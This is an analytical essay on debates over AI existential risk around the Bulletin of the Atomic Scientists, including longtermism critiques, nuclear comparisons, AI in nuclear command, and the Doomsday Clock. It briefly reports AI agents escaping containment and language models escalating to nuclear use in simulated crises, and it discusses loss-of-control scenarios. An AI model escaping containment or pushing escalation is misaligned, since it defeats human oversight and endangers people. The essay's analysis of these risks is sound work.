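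California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One would expect the reverse if talk of extinction had been distracting legislators from present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, did emphasize existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues weigh both cases and conclude that the distraction charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Readers may want to consider that one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, but the California example is easy to check independently.

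### Mecklin's defense

A week after Goudarzi's article, a Columbia Journalism Review interviewer asked John Mecklin about an apparent irony. Goudarzi had criticized people for sounding the alarm about technology they had built, but veterans of the Manhattan Project had founded the Bulletin after doing the same. Mecklin saw no inconsistency. He said the article "merely noted" that AI was already causing significant problems and that some observers suspected the warnings were meant to distract from efforts to regulate those problems.

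That undersells the article, because Goudarzi did not attribute the remarks about the loudest voices and about innovation to any observer but made them herself, and she quoted no one in reply to Bender. The comparison with the Bulletin's founders is also closer than Mecklin allowed. Many of them had worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, which is the same argument from competition. Unlike the founders, who were not selling bombs, several signers of the extinction statement ran companies that sold AI.

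Mecklin's view of the warnings was more favorable than the article's. He thought they would be useful if they led governments to take AI's possible downsides seriously and start working out how to manage them. That could happen even if some signers had selfish motives.

### How longtermists rank dangers

Other critics object less to the companies than to the movements behind much of the worry. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health charities, and others work on existential risk. Some of the second group are longtermists. The case for longtermism starts from "the simple idea that future people matter," according to Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), a reposted article that supports the view. In outline, the argument runs:

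1. People who will live in the future matter morally, as people alive today do.
2. If humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. What we do now can affect whether they live at all, and how well.
4. So improving the far future is a key moral priority, and preventing extinction is an especially important part of it.

Few people reject the first premise outright, since much of the case for cutting emissions depends on it. The third is harder to defend. We can rarely predict what an action will do in 500 years, because most effects fade or get lost among others. Extinction is an exception because its effects would not fade, which helps explain why longtermists focus on it so much.

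In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He counted events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, a standard close to Torres's 2017 definition. Taken at face value, his estimates imply that reducing the risk from AI by one hundredth would do as much good as eliminating the risk from climate change, because either would lower the total risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

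Ord's figures are personal judgments, and the ranking depends almost entirely on them. If he also put the chance from AI at 1 in 1,000, the two dangers would rank equally under the same philosophy. The comparison also leaves out all harms from which humanity would recover, including most of what climate scientists expect.

### Torres on longtermism and climate change

In the Bulletin essay *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, Torres (2022) attacked this way of ranking dangers. The essay is mainly about climate change, but underrating that danger is one way to end up giving AI too much priority.

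The target was the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill wrote that it was hard to see how even 7 to 10 degrees Celsius of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization, and that his best guess was that farming would survive even 15 degrees. But in the passage that Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes, he also says that extreme warming would be disastrous for poor tropical countries and calls this "a colossal injustice."

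Torres sent the section on farming to Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, who called the claim about 15 degrees of warming "complete nonsense." Freethought Blogs' *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces his reply and one from Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilizations at Cambridge. Kemp expected 10 degrees of warming to displace billions of people and expose billions to lethal heat. He told Torres it was "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because some places could still grow food.

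Readers' comments under the essay include some of the best objections to it and one of the best arguments for it. Torres had written that longtermist writing leaves readers with a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis, but the sources cited for this are far from rosy. One reader went through them and found warnings of mass poverty, hunger, refugee crises and many deaths. What the sources denied was that climate change was likely to cause extinction, or they said that other problems were more neglected.

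A follow-up comment nevertheless sided with Torres on farming. MacAskill had focused on the temperatures that kill crops, roughly 45 to 47 degrees. But his own source put more emphasis on heat during flowering, when 30 to 34 degrees can destroy nearly the whole harvest even if the plants survive.

Someone writing on behalf of the book's team made a more serious complaint. Torres had claimed that the team never consulted five of the experts MacAskill thanked. The commenter replied that the team had contacted at least four of them, had thanked one by mistake, and had told the Bulletin all this before publication. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the Bulletin published a claim it had reason to doubt. That would not affect what Lenton and Kemp said about the climate.

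### From defending the argument to attacking the movement

Torres wrote this essay five years after the one defending the idea that superintelligence is an existential threat. Torres had been a longtermist in between, but had publicly broken with longtermism by 2021. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres attacked both concepts and contrasted the devastation that climate change will cause with the priorities of wealthy people who worry about AI. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined "TESCREAL," an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

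The change is narrower than it looks, because Torres did not mention longtermism in any of the five premises in 2017, and the worry about AI does not depend on it. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone yet to be born. Longtermism matters when the probability is tiny. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is eight, and only the huge number of possible future lives could justify a large effort to prevent the catastrophe.

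Torres is also still worried about AI, and goes further than the pause letter. Brennan reports in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Brennan grants that the acronym helps point out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will transform the world. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when someone can worry about AI without wanting to settle the stars. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to an earlier Torres essay, similarly argues that much of what Torres attacks is technological utopianism, which some early longtermists favored but which the broader view does not require.

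Torres argues that longtermists could justify neglecting or even harming living people for the sake of trillions of future ones. Brennan answers that there is little evidence that longtermists act this way. Large funders in the movement support charities for people alive today as well as work on the future. People who worry about advanced AI generally expect it within decades and do not base their argument on one-in-a-billion chances.

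Brennan argues that longtermism should make people care more about climate change, because even Ord's 1 in 1,000 is an alarming chance of losing the whole future. If we took that seriously, we might consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Torres is right that longtermists rank climate change below AI, but they can still give it more weight than most people do. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is a factual one about how likely each danger is. Sympathizers disagree about this among themselves. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* defends Ord's version of the ethics but disputes his ranking of climate change.

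Brennan's essay is weaker where it criticizes Torres's own ideals. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan replies that premature babies and many disabled people would die as a result. That is a strong objection to halting innovation, but Torres could still be right about what is wrong with other people's plans for the future.

### Does it matter who holds the view?

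An Undark article questions the doomers' motives too, asking why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork." One answer it offers is that warning about a hypothetical danger requires less sacrifice from AI companies than fixing the harms they already cause. In Salon (2024), Torres argued that doomers did more than anyone to start the race they now fear, by popularizing the idea of AGI, organizing conferences about it and going to work for the leading companies.

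If Torres's history is right, the doomers' earlier efforts backfired, which is a good reason to distrust their judgment about strategy. But the danger would be no smaller, and if they started a reckless race, we have more to worry about.

Yudkowsky's record raises a similar problem. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), about a book he cowrote, recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But the reviewer adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

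Motive and track record matter most when someone asks to be believed without giving reasons. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not it saw a danger, because the warning makes its product sound powerful, the warning is no evidence of danger. A warning counts for more when it comes from someone who gave up a job to be able to speak, as Hinton did. The extinction statement contains no argument, only a sentence and a list of names, so criticism of its signers bears directly on whether to believe it. Torres's 2017 essay sets out premises that readers can check, and Torres's later break with longtermism made none of them less likely to be true.

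## Whether AI is a danger on the scale of nuclear war

The extinction statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. People who agree that it belongs there may mean that AI could itself end civilization, as a superintelligence beyond human control might, or that AI is a threat multiplier, which makes nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. These dangers need different remedies. Keeping AI out of the systems that launch nuclear weapons would make an accidental war less likely, but it would do little about a superintelligence with other ways of harming people.

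### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

In May 2023, Rachel Bronson coauthored a *Newsweek* article whose headline called AI "the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century." The comparison could hardly be stronger, but the headline is short enough to fit either claim. The next month, Mecklin cited the article to the Columbia Journalism Review as an example of the range of views at the Bulletin.

In the Bulletin, Stewart (2023) argued that the nuclear model is a poor fit for regulating AI (*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*). OpenAI had suggested that AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards give confidence that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for. In *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the nuclear chapter of this year's Clock statement, the board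 could specify how much highly enriched Iranian uranium worried it (more than 400 kilograms), even though nobody was sure what had become of it. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Nuclear weapons were also never a consumer product, whereas ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb*.

A Bulletin newsletter (2023) summarized Stewart's view that AI and nuclear weapons could both destroy the world, but that it is less clear how AI would do it. A disaster is harder to prevent when we don't know how it would happen, but we can infer little from that uncertainty about how likely it is.

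In February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat* that AI resembles nuclear winter more than a nuclear explosion. An explosion is sudden, and its cause is obvious. In the nuclear winter that may follow, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve in countries that no missile hit. AI, they argue, also disrupts global systems in complex ways that are hard to predict. They write that while commentators worry about machines taking over, "artificial un-intelligence" is already causing harm, as disinformation breeds distrust, social media algorithms drive people apart, and fake images and video weaken their shared sense of what is real.

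They think the extinction statement revives an early Cold War habit of judging nuclear weapons by their immediate effects. In practice, they worry about "all-or-nothing thinking," which they blame for some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. This could happen again, because a government that expects the first country with superintelligence to win everything will accept almost any risk to be first and give little attention to damage that builds up slowly.

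But a misaligned AI that could plan might well work around people's defenses, whereas the smoke in a nuclear winter would not respond to measures such as switching to hardier crops. Nuclear winter would also start with a war, while the damage from disinformation has no such starting point. The essay is about *today's* threat and the extinction statement is mainly about future ones, so they could both be right.

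Comparing AI to nuclear winter is not reassuring, since researchers who model a large nuclear war often expect hunger to kill more people than the explosions. The essay disputes how an AI catastrophe would unfold more than how bad it could get. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer recover. An accumulative catastrophe could in principle end civilization without a nuclear war. Still, most of Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples support the claim that AI is a threat multiplier, because distrust and fake videos probably do the most harm by keeping people from dealing with other threats.

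### Giving control away

In July 2023, the Bulletin published *Artificial Escalation*, an article by Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. It accompanied a short film made for the institute. The film is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both built AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders. Events get out of control even though people take part in the decisions.

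The reasons given for keeping AI out of that network don't depend on superintelligence. No real data exists on how a nuclear conflict unfolds, so a system would have to learn from invented examples. Hackers could corrupt its data, and a failure in one part could spread to the rest. Two systems that had each passed their tests could also push each other to extremes, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. Prices regained most of the loss the same day, but a launched missile can't be recalled.

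The Bulletin article's best point is that people are more likely to give up control of AI "willingly under the illusion that they still have it" than to lose it to the rogue machine or human villain of most stories. An officer with minutes to decide, and no idea how the system reached its recommendation, will probably follow it, in which case having a human in the loop is not much of a safeguard.

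The article mainly supports the claim that AI is a threat multiplier, since the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. But it also describes a loss of control that doesn't require superintelligence, so someone who rejects most of Torres's 2017 essay could still accept that scenario.

### Does AI need a link to devices?

The Science and Security Board considered the same danger in its January 2024 Clock statement, *A moment of historic danger*. The board called existential risk from AI "highly contested" and argued that any physical threat from AI needs "a link to devices that can change the state of the physical world," giving the example of ChatGPT and the nuclear launch button. It accepted that people could create existential threats by putting AI in control of important physical systems. It also mentioned a robot-run laboratory that had used language models' output to create new materials.

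The premise is literally true, because software connected to nothing can't hurt anyone, but an AI system with internet access already has a possible route to a vast number of devices, including some that control power grids and laboratory equipment. It may also find routes that nobody meant to give it, as the AI agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council did when they escaped containment.

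Persuasion is a harder test for the premise because it works through a person, not a device. Suppose an AI system with no connection to any weapon produces a convincing fake video of an enemy preparing to attack, and a president sees it and orders a strike. Every device involved works as designed. Deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Daniel Holz, the board's chair, told the podcast host Liron Shapira (2026) that certain individuals could each end civilization within an hour, with "no checks and balances." The premise holds here only if the link can run through a person, and almost every AI system that people use has such a link.

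The launch in the launch-button example required both the AI and the missiles, so blaming the weapons, and "not AI," is a choice of label. By 2026 Holz drew that line less firmly. He imagined an AI in nuclear command that hallucinates and ends civilization, then asked Shapira which technology was to blame. For climate change, he suggested comparing a world that has it with a world that doesn't. The same comparison works for AI and doesn't require assigning blame.

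### What the board has said since

Two weeks after the 2024 statement, Bronson and Holz spoke at a public event in Chicago. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, Bronson said that AI had "the potential to be really dangerous" but that the board was "not yet convinced that it is an existential threat." In a clip of her remarks from that month, which Shapira played, she explained that the board wasn't yet convinced that AI was more than "a tool that individuals still have control over." She also mentioned the debates within the board that Mecklin has described.

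Holz agreed with her that day because the uncertainty about AI was so great. But he held AI to a stricter standard than misinformation, which he called an existential threat even while saying that social media would not directly wipe out humanity.

In January 2025 the board moved the Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight and again presented AI largely as aggravating other dangers. The summary in *Closer than ever* (2025) mentions combining AI with biological research, and groups AI with drones and hypersonic weapons as a means of aggression. The headline of the press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), also included the words "closest ever to human extinction." In the statement itself, the board wrote "catastrophe," which is vaguer and probably closer to what the Clock measures.

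In its 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, the board warned more specifically that AI could help someone design pathogens against which people have no effective defense. It also warned that the United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their armed forces, and that the Trump administration has revoked an executive order on AI safety. The board asked the three countries to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control.

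In the chapter on disruptive technologies, the board cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but AI might become part of the systems that support that decision. The board wrote that even then, relying too heavily on "black-box systems" could be a serious danger. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark had made much the same argument in 2023.

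All these warnings support the threat-multiplier claim. The terms "misalignment," "superintelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in the main statement or in its chapters on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies.

### Holz's 10 to 20 percent

Shapira interviewed Holz a few weeks after the 2026 statement came out. Holz distinguished his own view from the board's. His estimate of the chance that civilization will end from any cause over roughly a century peaked at 30 or 40 percent, perhaps 50, and he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20. For rogue AI by 2050, he said he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent," but he stressed the "big uncertainties" and was open to a much higher figure. Shapira's own estimate was about 50 percent.

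Holz gave his figure of 10 to 20 percent just after Shapira had described the event as losing control of an unaligned superintelligence. Shapira later restated the figure as the chance of "extincting everybody," and Holz did not correct him. But Holz had already said that he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen once people could no longer turn such a system off, and that he wouldn't claim we would then all be doomed. His estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is therefore probably lower, although he didn't give one.

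A 10 percent chance spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050 is about 0.4 percent a year, and a 20 percent chance is about 0.9 percent. For nuclear war, Shapira suggested roughly 1 percent a year, or about 21 percent by 2050. Holz called that estimate "very optimistic." In his personal view, then, losing control of AI is less likely than nuclear war, but not by an order of magnitude. This compares only how likely the two events are, since neither would necessarily kill everyone.

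Holz is also trying to write a "doomsday equation" that would give the Clock some mathematical basis. He has found that each danger yields a reasonable-sounding number by itself, but that even mild links between dangers change the result radically. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the annual chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The chance of a nuclear war by 2050 then rises from about 21 percent to 30 percent. That nine-point increase is nearly as large as Holz's lower figure for rogue AI, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Calling AI "only" a threat multiplier can therefore understate the danger.

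### What the Clock can register

Shapira complained that the Clock statement gives misalignment too little attention, and that readers would never guess the board's chair took it so seriously. "We may not explicitly list it," Holz conceded, but he said it was definitely one of the reasons the board calls AI a growing concern. He pointed to the board's calls for regulation and guardrails, and said misalignment was at least what he had in mind when he read them. He promised to read the statement again.

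The text of the Clock statement supports Shapira. Someone already worried about misalignment could read that concern into the criticism of the revoked safety order, but other readers will find only hallucinations, pathogens, weapons and deepfakes. Shapira also read out an endorsement that Jon Wolfsthal, a board member, had written for Eliezer Yudkowsky's book. Wolfsthal wrote that the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation" and called on governments to act. Holz said the endorsement was consistent with the Clock statement. The call for government action is consistent with it, but the statement contains nothing like the claim about annihilation.

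Holz's defense was that the Clock has to express everything in one number. The board mostly looks at what has changed over the past year and tries not to make too many predictions. It can base estimates of nuclear risk on history, while AI remains in a "cloud of uncertainty."

A Clock that works this way can miss a steady danger. If the chance of losing control of AI were 0.9 percent every year, no year would be worse than the one before, so AI would give the board no reason to move the hand. Yet the chance would add up to 20 percent by 2050. The real danger would probably be small while AI systems were weak and then rise as they improved, perhaps quickly, and a board that looks back once a year might notice too late.

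However, the Clock can reflect what people do about AI. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the hands move depending on whether people have acted against the threats, and revoking a safety order is a step backward. Holz said the board also considers what it has learned in the past year. New evidence about misalignment could therefore move the hands even if the danger is not new.

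The board also sometimes warns about dangers that don't exist yet. Nobody has built a mirror cell, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules of life and might escape the normal controls on growth. The 2026 statement calls mirror life "a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth" and urges countries to prevent it. The focus on the past year therefore can't fully explain why misalignment is missing. Perhaps mirror life was included partly because scientists from nine countries had jointly warned about it, whereas the board had found AI experts divided.

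### Too little about AI, or too much?

Shapira thinks AI belongs in a category of its own because people may manage to live with nuclear weapons for decades more, while superintelligence could be a few years away and would leave no second chance. Holz answered that people were lucky to survive the Cold War, and that their odds of doing so were probably worse than even. He thinks the situation is now more unstable because China has joined the arms race and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

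Kelly (2024), in *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk*, had argued in the Bulletin that such rankings are irrelevant to whether society should address AI. Anyone who accepts that AI might be an existential threat should want it addressed, even if something else worries them more. That is a good reason to act on both threats, but the board still has to decide what to emphasize in a short statement.

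The June 2026 article in AI Frontiers makes the opposite complaint, that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons. It cites the Clock as an example and says the board moved it to 85 seconds because of this fear. That is unfair, because the board also gave wars, lapsing treaties, climate change and mirror life as reasons.

The article is more convincing on whether leaders would let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. A recent US defense law calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. In simulated crises at King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, but no government is known to be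 offering them control over real ones.

The article itself warns that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Countries that think the winner of the AI race takes all will feel less secure the harder they race. Fakes and faulty analysis will mislead leaders, who will have less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, but AI-guided hypersonic weapons could cut that to under 10 minutes. This is close to the board's view of AI as a threat multiplier.

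The real disagreement is with Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark, who expect people to defer to machines. AI Frontiers replies that political leaders are far too sure of themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That may be true, but AI could still shape a decision that no leader delegates to it, because leaders' judgment depends on what they are shown, and a president with six minutes can't check much of it.

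None of this counts against Shapira's main worry, because a rogue superintelligence would not need anyone to grant it launch authority. One can think both that the public debate has focused too much on AI control of nuclear launches and that the Clock statement has focused too little on misalignment.

People at the Bulletin are still discussing the link between AI and nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mecklin moderated a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems that included two Nobel laureates and a participant from OpenAI. The board issued its latest Clock statement in January, before Bengio told the Security Council about AI agents escaping containment. His account bears directly on the reason Bronson gave for the board's doubts in 2024, which was that people might still be in control.
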